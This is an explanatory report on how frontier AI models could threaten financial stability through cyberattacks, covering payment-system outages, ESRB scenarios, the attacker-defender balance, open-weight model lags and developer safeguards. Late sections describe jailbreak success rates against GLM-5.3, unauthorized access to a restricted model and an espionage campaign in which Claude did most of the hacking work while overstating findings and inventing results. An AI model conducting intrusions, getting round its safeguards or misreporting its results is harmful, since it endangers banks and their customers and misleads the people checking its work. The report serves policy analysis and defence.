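An outage at a third-party provider, such as a cloud company, stops the services that banks run there, even if the banks' own software is sound. An intruder at a software supplier can also use the supplier's updates to get into its customers' systems. In 2017, attackers hid malware called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world. The ECB counts NotPetya among the few real examples of a major cyber crisis.

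About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks starts with a third-party provider, EconoTimes reports. The ECB says banks have outsourced much of their IT to a few large companies outside the EU. These companies may be better at security than most banks, and some have early access to the best AI models. Moving to a large provider can therefore make each bank safer but raise the chance that many fail on the same day.

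Using several suppliers helps less than it seems to if they all rely on the same company. According to DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper from Dubai's financial regulator, a varied set of direct suppliers can hide dependence on the same infrastructure, AI models or login services. EU firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that these registers may miss companies further down the chain, and some firms are exempt.

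### A payment or clearing system with no substitute

Fedwire moves about $4.6 trillion on an average business day. Banks count on money arriving in the morning to make payments in the afternoon, so they hold much less cash than they pay out. If Fedwire stops, a bank that is owed $2 billion can't use it to pay others, who may in turn be unable to pay. If a clearing house stops, its members may not know how much they owe or whether a trade has gone through. Customers can change banks, but there is often nowhere else to send these payments and trades.

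An attack on a single large bank can cause a similar shortage. If the bank can still receive payments but can't send them, it drains money from the other banks. Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee, economists then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, modelled this in 2020 and found that a stoppage at any of the five most active US banks would affect 38% of the payment network on average. The effect grew if other banks reacted by holding back their own payments.

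An attacker who changes records could do more lasting harm than one who stops the system. Aldasoro and colleagues note that disruptions to payment and trading platforms can be hard to detect and unwind. If someone alters balances for a week before anyone notices, later payments will have relied on the false figures, and restoring a backup from before the attack would erase a week of genuine transactions.

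When hackers break into a bank, other firms may disconnect from it to protect themselves. If they all do, the bank can't make payments even if its own payment system still works. The DFSA paper warns more generally that defensive steps that each protect one firm can together amplify a disruption.

### When depositors and lenders lose confidence

The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) describes how a bank's extreme losses from a cyberattack could lead to a wider crisis. Lenders become reluctant to fund the bank, people start to doubt that it is solvent, and the trouble spreads to other markets.

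Suppose depositors withdraw €20 billion from a bank that has €15 billion in cash. It must borrow the other €5 billion or sell bonds. If other banks are selling the same bonds and the price has dropped by 10%, the bank has to sell bonds that were worth almost €5.6 billion to raise the €5 billion, and it loses nearly €600 million. Economists call this kind of forced selling a fire sale, and it also causes losses for everyone else who holds those bonds, including banks that were not hacked.

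A cyberattack makes this worse because outsiders can't easily tell which banks are safe. When a property loan goes bad, investors can look for other banks with similar loans, but when attackers break in through an unknown flaw, they can't easily find out which other banks have it, and the banks may not know either. The ESRB fears that repeated disruptions, even short ones, could lead people to move their money to places that seem safer, including other countries.

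False rumours could have the same effect. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues warn in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) that AI-generated disinformation may amplify herd behaviour when markets are already under stress. A bank whose website is down would struggle to disprove a rumour.

### The ESRB's three scenarios

The ESRB wrote three hypothetical scenarios to show how these dangers might develop. It orders them by severity but assigns no probabilities, and says they are neither predictions nor successive stages of an escalating crisis.

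In the mildest scenario, criminals use frontier models to rob smaller banks, non-bank lenders and crypto firms. Most banks suffer only minor losses, though one fails and the authorities have to wind it up or restructure it. Some crypto firms go bankrupt. Customers of small banks move their deposits to larger ones, and rating agencies downgrade the small banks, which drives more money away. The financial system keeps working throughout.

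In the second scenario, foreign intelligence services use the models to spy on large banks and central banks. Within three months, they have access to most of these banks. The banks notice oddities but attribute them to noise in their systems. Payments continue as normal. The harm is a slow loss of secrets, trust and market share, as foreign competitors use stolen information to win business from EU firms.

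In the most severe scenario, a hostile state obtains a frontier model and gets into payment, clearing and settlement systems. When it fears discovery, it attacks them all at once and spreads disinformation to frighten the public. It also leaks the model so that criminals and activists join in. Backup arrangements are not enough, and the damage to the EU's financial sector is severe and lasting.

The thefts in India and at Binance in autumn 2026 partly resembled the mildest scenario, although no one has proven that the Binance attackers used AI. Customers have shown no sign so far of leaving small banks for large ones, which would be the next step.

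All three scenarios assume that EU defenders lack models as good as the attackers', so they are a poor guide to what would happen if both sides had equally good models. The most severe scenario also requires a state willing to damage a financial system that its own economy may be connected to.

### The IMF's "blast radius" argument

Adrian and colleagues, writing for the IMF, argue that AI threatens financial stability more by making familiar attacks faster and more widespread than by creating new kinds of attack. AI models make it possible to find flaws sooner, and because many firms run the same software, an attacker can strike them all before they have time to patch it. Incidents that would once have happened months apart can then happen at the same time.

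The known cases fit this argument fairly well. The attackers in India and Mexico used ordinary methods, but AI helped them work faster or hit more targets. Adrian and colleagues also cite CrowdStrike's estimate that activity by attackers using AI rose 89% between 2024 and 2025, though such counts are uncertain because AI use is hard to detect.

If the argument is right, banks mostly need to apply existing defences more widely and quickly. Dividing a network into separate parts, for example, limits the damage an intruder can do, whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. Adrian and colleagues acknowledge that such controls can be costly and difficult to introduce, and they don't rule out that a more fundamental overhaul may be needed later.

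In May, the IMF said the danger was still limited because few people had access to the strongest models and closed financial software was harder to attack than open-source code. It expected both protections to erode quickly. The limit on access has since weakened a good deal because OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale in September, though with safeguards. Closed code probably still gives some protection, since an attacker usually can't read the source code of a bank's ledger. But the ledger runs on an operating system and a database that the attacker may be able to study. The small suppliers that write specialised financial software can also be slow to patch it, which is a particular problem in poorer countries.

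### Why firms search too little for shared flaws

Suppose 200 banks use the same open-source library. A thorough search for flaws would cost $200,000 and reduce each bank's expected losses by $5,000. The banks would save $1 million in total, but each would prefer that somebody else pay, because no single bank would spend $200,000 to save itself $5,000.

Economists call this an externality, because most of the benefit goes to firms that didn't pay for it. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that it may lead firms to invest too little in finding and reporting flaws. A bank that reports a flaw uses staff time and may have to answer awkward questions about its own systems, while its competitors get the fix for free. In the example, a joint search would cost each bank only $1,000. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore favour coordinated scanning and information-sharing.

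This argument is based on incentives, not on a measurement of how far firms fall short in searching for flaws. AI may also reduce the problem. If a model cut the cost of the search to $4,000, each bank would gain from doing it alone. But 200 banks might then run nearly the same search and send the same reports to a few volunteers, who would still have to check them and write the patches while getting even less of the benefit than the banks. Coordination would still help, but more of the money should go to repairs.

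Bug bounties are one way to correct the incentive. Aldasoro and colleagues cite a report that most bounty schemes are cutting their payouts because AI has made flaws easier to find. Smaller payouts make sense for a company with more reports than it can handle, but they also give outsiders less reason to report a flaw instead of selling it.

### What would limit the damage

Euro area banks are well placed to absorb losses. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) reports that they have ample cash and other liquid assets, sizeable spare capital and robust profits. A theft as large as the one at Binance would hurt a big bank but probably not destroy it. Capital helps much less against a long stoppage than against theft, because it can't restart a payment system.

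Central bank lending can give a solvent bank time to repair its systems. In November 1985, a software fault left the Bank of New York able to receive and pay for government bonds but unable to deliver them to buyers and collect the money. By the end of the day it was more than $20 billion short, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it the money overnight. The fault did not become a crisis, but the Fed knew what the bank owned and had a working payment system, Fedwire. An attack could remove either advantage by corrupting the bank's records or stopping Fedwire. Adrian and colleagues want central banks to plan for providing emergency cash during a cyberattack.

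**Deposit insurance** gives most households little reason to join a run, because it covers up to €100,000 per depositor at each bank in the EU and $250,000 in the United States, but companies and wealthy customers often have much more than that in one bank. The insurance pays out only when a bank fails, so it doesn't help someone who can't pay the rent because their bank's systems are down.

**Backups** work well when a machine breaks. Many banks copy their data to a second site almost immediately, so the second site can take over within minutes. But if an attacker changes the data, the system copies the false data too. Banks also need older copies that an intruder on the network can't reach, and a way to tell which copy is the last good one. The DFSA paper similarly distinguishes between restoring a service and the potentially much longer process of restoring it with confidence in its data,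 user identities and transaction records.

Manual procedures can cover only the most urgent payments. Fedwire handles almost 900,000 transfers on an average business day. Staff might arrange a few hundred of the largest by telephone, but not the rest. For shops and households, the main alternative is cash, and the ECB suggests that people keep enough of it.

These protections are most likely to fail when many firms need them at once. Two banks may have hired the same specialists to rebuild their systems, or plan to move their work to the same cloud company. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors global financial risks, told firms in August to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms". The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027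 test of firms' ability to keep operating, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which the authorities must respond to several cyber incidents at once.

### What past outages showed

Central banks' payment systems have failed without any attack. The Bank of England's main system stopped for several hours in August 2023, delaying house purchases. In February 2025, a hardware fault stopped the euro area's TARGET system, which settles large payments and securities trades, for much of a day. Adrian and colleagues cite both as evidence that operational problems can spread to core markets. Neither failure caused a crisis, and neither did the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024.

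These cases show that modern finance can survive losing an important system for a day. They are weaker evidence about an attack, because an attacker may try to prevent recovery. The attacker might disable the backup as well, choose a day when investors are already nervous, and strike again after the system restarts. No major economy has recently had to manage without its main payment system for a week, so nobody knows how soon lenders would stop trusting each other.

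### How large the losses could be

Financial firms' past losses from cyber incidents have been small for an industry of this size. In 2024, the IMF put the direct losses they had reported over two decades at about $12 billion. That total is probably too low, since firms don't report every incident. The World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024) notes that indirect losses and damage to reputation would make it much higher. The Binance thieves took more than half that amount in one day, so past averages are a poor guide to the worst case.

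In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and researchers at Cambridge modelled a much larger event, a hypothetical attack on a major payments system that disrupts businesses worldwide. They estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, with a range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion depending on the attack's severity. They did the work before frontier models could carry out such attacks, and the wide range shows how much the estimate depends on their assumptions.

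## Does frontier AI favour attackers or defenders?

Financial authorities mostly expect attackers to gain more from frontier models, at least at first. The ESRB predicts a "decisive short to medium-term advantage for attackers". Aldasoro and colleagues say more cautiously that the costs may favour attackers. Researchers were debating whether cyber conflict favours attackers or defenders before frontier models existed, and they have not settled the question. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for each side.

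There are four main views on whether AI favours those who attack banks or those who defend them. Attackers may gain an advantage because they need only one way in. They may have an advantage now but lose it as defenders find and fix flaws. The outcome may depend on how well each side organises its work. Or AI may matter less than whether a bank has installed patches and protected its passwords.

### One way in

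A bank has to protect every system it runs, while an attacker can pick the weakest. If each system has a chance *p* of containing an opening, it is closed with a chance of 1 − *p*. For *n* systems, the chance that at least one is open is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose outsiders can reach 200 of a bank's systems, and each has a 0.5% chance of being open to attack. On average only one system is open, but the chance that at least one is open is 63%. If the bank uses AI to find and fix flaws and halves each system's chance of being open to 0.25%, the overall chance falls only to 39%. To reduce it to 5%, the bank would have to cut each system's chance to about a twentieth of its original level. Taking half the systems off the internet would help as much as halving each system's chance, and may be easier.

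This is a good argument that defenders start at a disadvantage, but they had the same disadvantage before AI. A new model may let attackers recognise twice as many openings, which doubles *p*. If it also lets the bank close half of them, *p* returns to its original value. AI makes things worse only if it helps attackers more than it helps the bank. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that the balance can shift towards attackers even if both sides adopt the models at the same pace, because the attacker pays to find only one route while the defender pays to guard them all. They add that defenders may need to spend more on computing to detect and answer a growing number of cheap attacks.

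The formula also assumes that the systems are independent, so an opening in one doesn't make an opening in another more likely. But real systems share software. In the extreme case, all 200 run the same program, and any flaw that opens one opens them all. The chance of at least one opening is then only 0.5%, but an opening lets the attacker into every system. A bank whose systems share a lot of software therefore has openings less often than the formula implies, but they tend to expose more systems at once.

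More importantly, the formula covers only the first break-in. Suppose the intruder must then get past three more barriers without being caught, such as a separated network, a security key and an independent check on payments. If the chance of passing each is 50%, the chance of a completed theft is 63% × 0.5³, or about 8%. Inside the network, the burden partly shifts to the intruder, who has to get every step right because the bank needs to notice only one of them.

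Layers of defence don't remove the problem, because AI may help attackers with each step. If a better model raises the chance of passing each barrier from 50% to 80%, the chance of a completed theft goes from 8% to 32%. The barriers may also share a weakness, since one administrator's stolen credentials can get an attacker past several at once. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect (cited in Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Attacks by the stronger models released since then may be harder to detect.

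### When a cheap attack pays

An attacker can also try repeatedly. Twelve independent attempts, each with an 8% chance of success, give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Attempts on the same bank are unlikely to be independent, because the bank may learn from the first few, but an attacker can spread them over twelve banks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of each attempt.

An attack breaks even when the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it equals the cost:

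break-even prize = cost of one attempt ÷ chance of success

The costs below are the midpoints of the BIS estimates for Mythos Preview and for cheap models such as DeepSeek. The chances of success are invented.

| Cost of one attempt | Chance of success | Prize needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $7,500 | 1% | $750,000 |
| $75 | 1% | $7,500 |
| $7,500 | 0.1% | $7.5 million |
| $75 | 0.1% | $75,000 |

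At a 1% chance of success, the expensive attack pays off only if the target has at least $750,000 to steal. The cheap one breaks even at $7,500, which makes small firms and many private customers' accounts worth attacking. Criminals may also start to target small credit unions they used to ignore.

A bank can raise the break-even prize again by making attacks less likely to succeed. If better defences cut the chance of success from 1% to 0.1%, the attacker needs a prize ten times as large to break even. That only partly offsets the hundredfold difference in price between the two models. However, this comparison assumes that both models succeed equally often, and the cheaper one would probably succeed less often.

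Computing is also only part of an attack's cost. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, but it overstated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check them. Thieves also have to pay for mule accounts and launder the money. Suppose the checking, mule accounts and laundering cost $2,000 per attempt. At a 1% chance of success, the break-even prize is then $950,000 with the expensive model and $207,500 with the cheap one. A hundredfold fall in the price of computing cuts the break-even prize by less than a factor of five, and an even cheaper model would hardly lower it further. Banks and police may therefore gain more from making stolen money hard to move than the price of AI would suggest.

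These financial calculations don't apply to a government that wants to disrupt a payment system, because it isn't seeking a profit and may value the disruption far more than any loss a bank could record.

### Attackers first, defenders later

The ESRB's forecast is based on three imbalances, one of which is between countries. Nearly all the leading AI companies are in the United States or China, so banks in the EU depend on foreign companies and governments for access to the best models.

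A criminal group can use a new model the day it gets access, while approval procedures and slow suppliers delay a bank. The ESRB also expects many more groups to become a serious threat to financial firms, because groups that could never have carried out an advanced attack will be able to do so on a fairly small budget.

Finally, large banks can afford defences that small ones can't. Some costs, such as software licences, specialist staff and dealing with regulators, don't shrink in proportion to the bank. Suppose a basic programme costs €2 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a bank that earns €10 billion and 10% for one that earns €20 million. As attacks get cheaper, attackers can break even on smaller gains, so small banks become more attractive targets just as the cost of defending them rises. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry schemes so that firms can share the work.

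These are solid reasons to expect trouble in the near term. The ESRB gives much less support for its view that the models' defensive capabilities will probably outweigh their offensive ones in the longer term. It says this happened in earlier technological shifts, but it doesn't name one or say when to expect the reversal. One plausible example is fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of random input to see what breaks it. Attackers can do this too, but large software makers now do it all the time and fix much of what they find before release.

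A better argument for the reversal is that a program contains a limited number of flaws, and each fix removes one for good. If defenders find and fix flaws faster than programmers add them, fewer remain and attackers have to work harder to find each one.

A simple example, again with invented numbers, shows what this depends on. A program starts with 1,000 flaws that current models can find. Each month, its maintainers fix 10% of the remaining flaws, and new code adds 20:

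flaws next month = 0.9 × flaws this month + 20

After a year, about 430 flaws are left, and after two years about 260. The number never falls below 200, because at that point the maintainers fix 10%, or 20 flaws, each month, and another 20 arrive. If AI coding tools help programmers write twice as much code of the same quality, 40 flaws arrive each month and the floor rises to 400. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that people with little expertise are already using AI to produce software that then spreads into companies and open-source projects. But AI can also check new code before anyone uses it. If that check catches three-quarters of the original 20 flaws, five get through each month and the floor drops to 50.

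The other objection is that nobody knows how large the stock of flaws is. A better model may find another 500 in a program that earlier models missed. The 81 flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox may be an example. If each new generation of models does the same, defenders have to start again several times a year, and whoever gets the new model first has the advantage each time.

The value of fixing flaws also depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same ones. If software has 1,000 flaws and its maintainers fix 100 at random, an attacker who has found one at random has only a 10% chance of losing it. If both sides use similar models, they probably find many of the same flaws first, so early fixes protect more than in this example. Design changes that block a whole route of attack, like Mozilla's, protect even more.

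The stock argument is most convincing for well-funded software such as browsers. It is weaker for banks, because the number of flaws in the maintainers' latest version may fall long before the number on banks' own machines does.

### Skill and organisation

Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, thinks it is a mistake to ask which side has the advantage in general. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, compares what each side gets from a particular operation with what it pays:

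(benefit of attack − cost of attack) compared with (benefit of defence − cost of defence)

The costs of attack and defence depend largely on how complicated each side's goal is and how well it manages complicated technology. On this account, attackers seem to have an advantage mainly because their goals have been simpler and defenders have managed their systems badly.

Slayton accepts that complexity helps attackers up to a point. If both sides search a huge system for randomly scattered flaws, the defender is unlikely to find every one first. But a well-run organisation can compensate, because it has full access to its own systems while an attacker can reach them only by certain routes. It can also check software for common mistakes before using it, and keep scanning and updating it afterwards. A bank can give a frontier model its source code, network plans and logs, which is much more information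 than an outside attacker could provide.

Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* concludes that attackers' advantages shrink when they target physical equipment instead of information. Its main evidence is Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme and set the programme back by less than three months. Slayton attributes the worm to the United States and Israel and estimates that it probably cost them much more than it cost Iran. To damage the centrifuges, the attackers had to learn how engineers ran them, and much of that knowledge was not on any computer.

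This view fits banks less well, because money is mostly information. An intruder still has to learn who approves payments and which transfers look normal, but can read much of that in emails, manuals and past transactions. The attackers in India knew enough about some firms' approval arrangements to change them.

AI also changes the costs that Slayton measured. In the Stuxnet case, the main expense on both sides was skilled labour, including the hackers who found and exploited zero-days and the administrators who defended the systems. Frontier models can now do a good deal of the hackers' work for between a few dollars and a few thousand. They can do some of the administrators' work too, but they can't make a committee approve a change or a supplier work faster. At least for defenders, the main constraint may have shifted since 2010 from the cost of labour to their own organisation's delays.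 This makes Slayton's point about management more important, though less reassuring than it was in 2017.

Walker reports that the ECB's 2026 review of banks found deficiencies at 92% of lenders, which can support either side of the argument. It suggests that banks have a lot of room to improve by managing their technology better, so Slayton may be right about what a good bank could achieve. But if few banks are well organised, attackers still have an advantage, and the ESRB may be right about what most banks will achieve.

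### The case for the basics

Woodward and Rogoyski, academics at the University of Surrey, wrote in August 2026 that basic security failings still accounted for most successful intrusions. The AI-assisted campaigns seen until then had exploited familiar weaknesses such as missing patches, default passwords and services that should not have been on the internet. In their view, AI lets attackers exploit such weaknesses on a larger scale but does not yet get them into organisations that have fixed those weaknesses.

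The espionage campaign of 2025 is their best example. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, some of them in finance, and got into only a few. The tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source. The new elements were how Claude coordinated them and the volume of work. An AI agent that tries old passwords at 30 organisations in an afternoon is dangerous, but each organisation can protect itself with measures that have been standard advice for years.

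Verizon's figures do not clearly support the claim that exploited flaws and stolen credentials cause most breaches. In those figures, 44% of breaches began with one or the other, so the claim holds only if one also counts credentials stolen or misused later in the attack, or other failings such as careless configuration. Some of the exploited flaws may also have been zero-days.

These statistics also reflect what attackers choose to do rather than what they can do. Attackers who can get in by an easy route don't need a harder one. If banks close the easy routes, some attackers will give up, but others will use a frontier model to look for harder ones. Basic security measures would still be worthwhile, but the remaining attacks would be more advanced.

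There are already signs that routine security maintenance isn't always enough. Attackers tried to exploit the PHP flaws before a patch came out, and GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest test network in every run. Woodward and Rogoyski wrote before either event. The test result doesn't refute their claim, because nobody was defending the network. But "not yet" was an important part of that claim, and it may not hold for much longer.

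However, the basics also include separated networks and independent checks on payments, which help against unknown flaws too. Probably the strongest reason to start with these is that a bank can put them in place without first deciding whether AI favours attackers.

### The ECB's November 2026 study

The newest official assessment is *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), a study by Jonas Wendelborn and three colleagues that the ECB published on 16 November. They compared the prices and test results of AI models and examined records of cyberattacks. They concluded that AI could put defenders at a disadvantage, at least in the near term, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026).

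The study argues that cheap AI agents make it easier to launch an attack, while defenders have to pay for the most advanced models, follow rules on how they use them and make decisions more slowly because of regulation. This agrees with the ESRB's forecast but isn't fully independent of it, since the president of the ECB also chairs the ESRB and the two bodies give many of the same reasons.

Two of the three burdens on defenders, rules and slow decisions, also fit Slayton's account because they are organisational. Banks and regulators could reduce both without waiting for better technology, which would shrink the disadvantage the study describes.

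The study found that Chinese models matched Mythos Preview on simpler cyber security tests within four months of its release, usually at a much lower cost than American models. Only the most advanced models could pass the harder tests. In July, a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, found a similar gap. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 took over AISI's simulated company network once in ten attempts, but that on a harder test of 41 browser flaws it never ran its own code, while the best closed models did so for about 20. So the $75 attack in the table is realistic against weak targets, but less so against a bank that has closed the easy ways in. This gives some support to the view that basic security measures matter most.

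The study also warns against relying on the basics alone. Even banks with strong security are at risk, it says, because they don't all have access to the best models and they depend on a small group of outside providers.

The study's records of attacks are the weakest part of the test. They come from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, a database of publicly reported attacks that had a political side or affected critical infrastructure. It leaves out many ransomware attacks carried out for money, which are among the crimes that cheap AI is most likely to encourage. Its criteria were broadened in February 2023, so part of the later rise in recorded attacks may come from that change. Recent attacks may also not be in it yet. The study is therefore better evidence about what attacks cost than about whether attackers or defenders are winning.

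### What would settle the question

The four answers lead to different predictions. If frontier AI simply favours attackers, losses should rise at well-run and badly run banks alike, and keep rising even when both sides have the same models. If defenders eventually overtake attackers, losses should rise and then fall. An earlier sign would be each new model finding fewer serious flaws in old, unchanged code for the same amount of searching.

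If organisation is decisive, banks with the same software and access to models should get very different results. Supervisors could check whether banks that patch and detect intruders quickly lose much less than the others. If the basics are decisive, attackers should still get in mainly through known flaws and weak passwords, and banks that have dealt with both should rarely suffer a serious breach. A series of thefts from such banks in which attackers got in through zero-days would be strong evidence against this view.

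Counting successful attacks is not enough to show whether frontier AI favours attackers or defenders. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts on banks in one year and 2% succeed, and the next year they make 1,000 and 0.5% succeed. Break-ins rise from two to five, although each attempt is only a quarter as likely to succeed. The public is worse off because attacks have become cheaper and criminals try more often, not because defences have weakened. Telling these causes apart requires counting failed attacks too, but banks that stop an attack early often don't know whether it was a serious attempt or who was behind it.

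Share prices are no easier to interpret. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the shares of several cyber security companies fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If investors had expected a wave of attacks, they might have bought those shares, since customers who fear attacks spend more on protection. Many observers thought investors feared that AI would make existing security products obsolete. But investors may also have expected companies to defend themselves with the new models, which would benefit banks and hurt only the firms that sell them security.

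## How long can defenders stay ahead by holding a model back?

Holding a model back can keep defenders ahead for about four to seven months, if the head start lasts until anyone can download an equally good model. It can end much sooner if a rival releases an equal model. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The case for restricted access depends on a head start, a period in which defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have. Defenders benefit only if they can find flaws, fix them and install the fixes before that period ends.

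### How far behind the open-weight models are

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. The lag had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. To measure it, AISI runs an open-weight model on its hacking tests, finds the closed model that did about as well, and counts the months between their release dates.

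GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On the ranges it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has 70 of them and only a few ranges. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it did not adapt its set-up to them.

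A lag calculated this way is correct only on the day the open-weight model comes out. The lag then grows as closed models improve, until a better open-weight model comes out.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), combines several tests into one ability score, which it compares with the scores of earlier American models. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solved the task half the time would then solve it 91% of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rates GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on hacking. In overall ability, it puts the model level with an OpenAI model from December 2025, a lag of six months.

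Crisanto and colleagues cite a longer lag of about eight months for Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4, and attribute it to AISI. The figure appears to come from CAISI, which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It covers general abilities, so it isn't comparable with AISI's figure of four to seven months for hacking.

Newer results are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, trails by six to seven months. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI performed about as well as a restricted Anthropic model that came out in June. Moonshot published the weights in November, about five months later.

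*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. Neither model solved Zero Energy, the range that OpenAI's newest models have beaten.

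A few months is a large gap when models improve this fast. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model four months behind the best can handle tasks about 55% as long, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about 36% as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both above that trend, so the gap behind them was probably larger.

### How the April head start ended

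| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Days after Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | 0 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | 16 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards | 63 |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Selected organisations | 63 |
| 16 June | GLM-5.2 | Anyone (open weights) | 70 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | Selected partners | 80 |
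| 16 July | Kimi K3 | The public, with open weights due by 27 July | 100 |
| 14 August | GLM-5.3 | Selected partners, then anyone about two weeks later | 129 |
| 4 September | GPT-6 Astra | The public, with safeguards | 150 |
| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | The public, then open weights in November | 177–207 |

GPT-5.5 was slightly weaker than Mythos Preview, which built more exploits and did better on AISI's cyber ranges. GPT-5.5 also came with safeguards, so its release helped criminals less than its test scores suggest.

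A handful of people in a private online forum did not have to wait for a rival's model, because they had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They apparently had it before CISA, the US cyber security agency, did, but reportedly did not use it for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected, according to Tech Brew (2026).

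If these people only used the model through a supplier, Anthropic could cut them off, which it could not do to someone with a copy of the weights. But the case shows how hard it is to share a model widely while keeping outsiders out. Suppose each organisation with access has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak is 39% with 50 organisations and 78% with 150. Widening the programme therefore helps more defenders but makes them more likely to lose their head start through a leak.

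Anthropic was the next to release the capability. On 22 May, it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview safely. Eighteen days later it put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on public sale with new safeguards. Anthropic had said in May that it hoped to do this soon, but 18 days is a short time to solve a problem that no company had solved. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards removed. The US export directive of 12 June followed concerns that users could get round the new safeguards.

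Open-weight models caught up last, and sources disagree about when. Writing for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and name GLM-5.3. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag is less alarming. If the lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matches the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The disagreement may come from the choice of tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on a test of finding known flaws, and that Z.ai had trained it specifically for such work.

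GLM-5.3 came out only two months after GLM-5.2 and uses the same base model. Z.ai says all of the improvement came from further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. An open-weight developer can therefore improve a model a lot without building a new one from scratch, which makes the next lag harder to predict. Z.ai also held back the weights, but only for two weeks of safety testing with vetted security firms, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

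### What safeguards can do

Safeguards let a company sell a powerful model without giving every customer access to all of its capabilities. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. They also run separate programs, called classifiers, that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and they monitor accounts and ban abusers. Security staff who have had their identity checked can get a version that refuses fewer requests.

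Most of this works only while the developer runs the model. Once people can download the weights, nobody can monitor their use or withdraw the model, and AISI says users can often undo the training too. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks. In Anthropic's tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same methods never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, but CAISI had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks.

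Even a developer with full control has trouble deciding what to block. A bank's engineer and a thief may both ask a model to check some code for common flaws. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, found that three leading models refused one request and accepted another that asked for exactly the same actions. The team argues that developers should judge what a request would technically achieve, because a user's stated purpose is unreliable. It proposes rating each request on five points:

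- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the work takes
- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often honest users ask for such things

A request to check code for flaws contributes little to an attack. If the user also asks for a working exploit, the model would do the main technical work, and if the user then asks it to find and attack targets, it would do almost everything. Linder and colleagues do not say where to draw the line, which depends on how much risk a company accepts. They also acknowledge that harm can build up over many requests, so rating each one separately is not enough.

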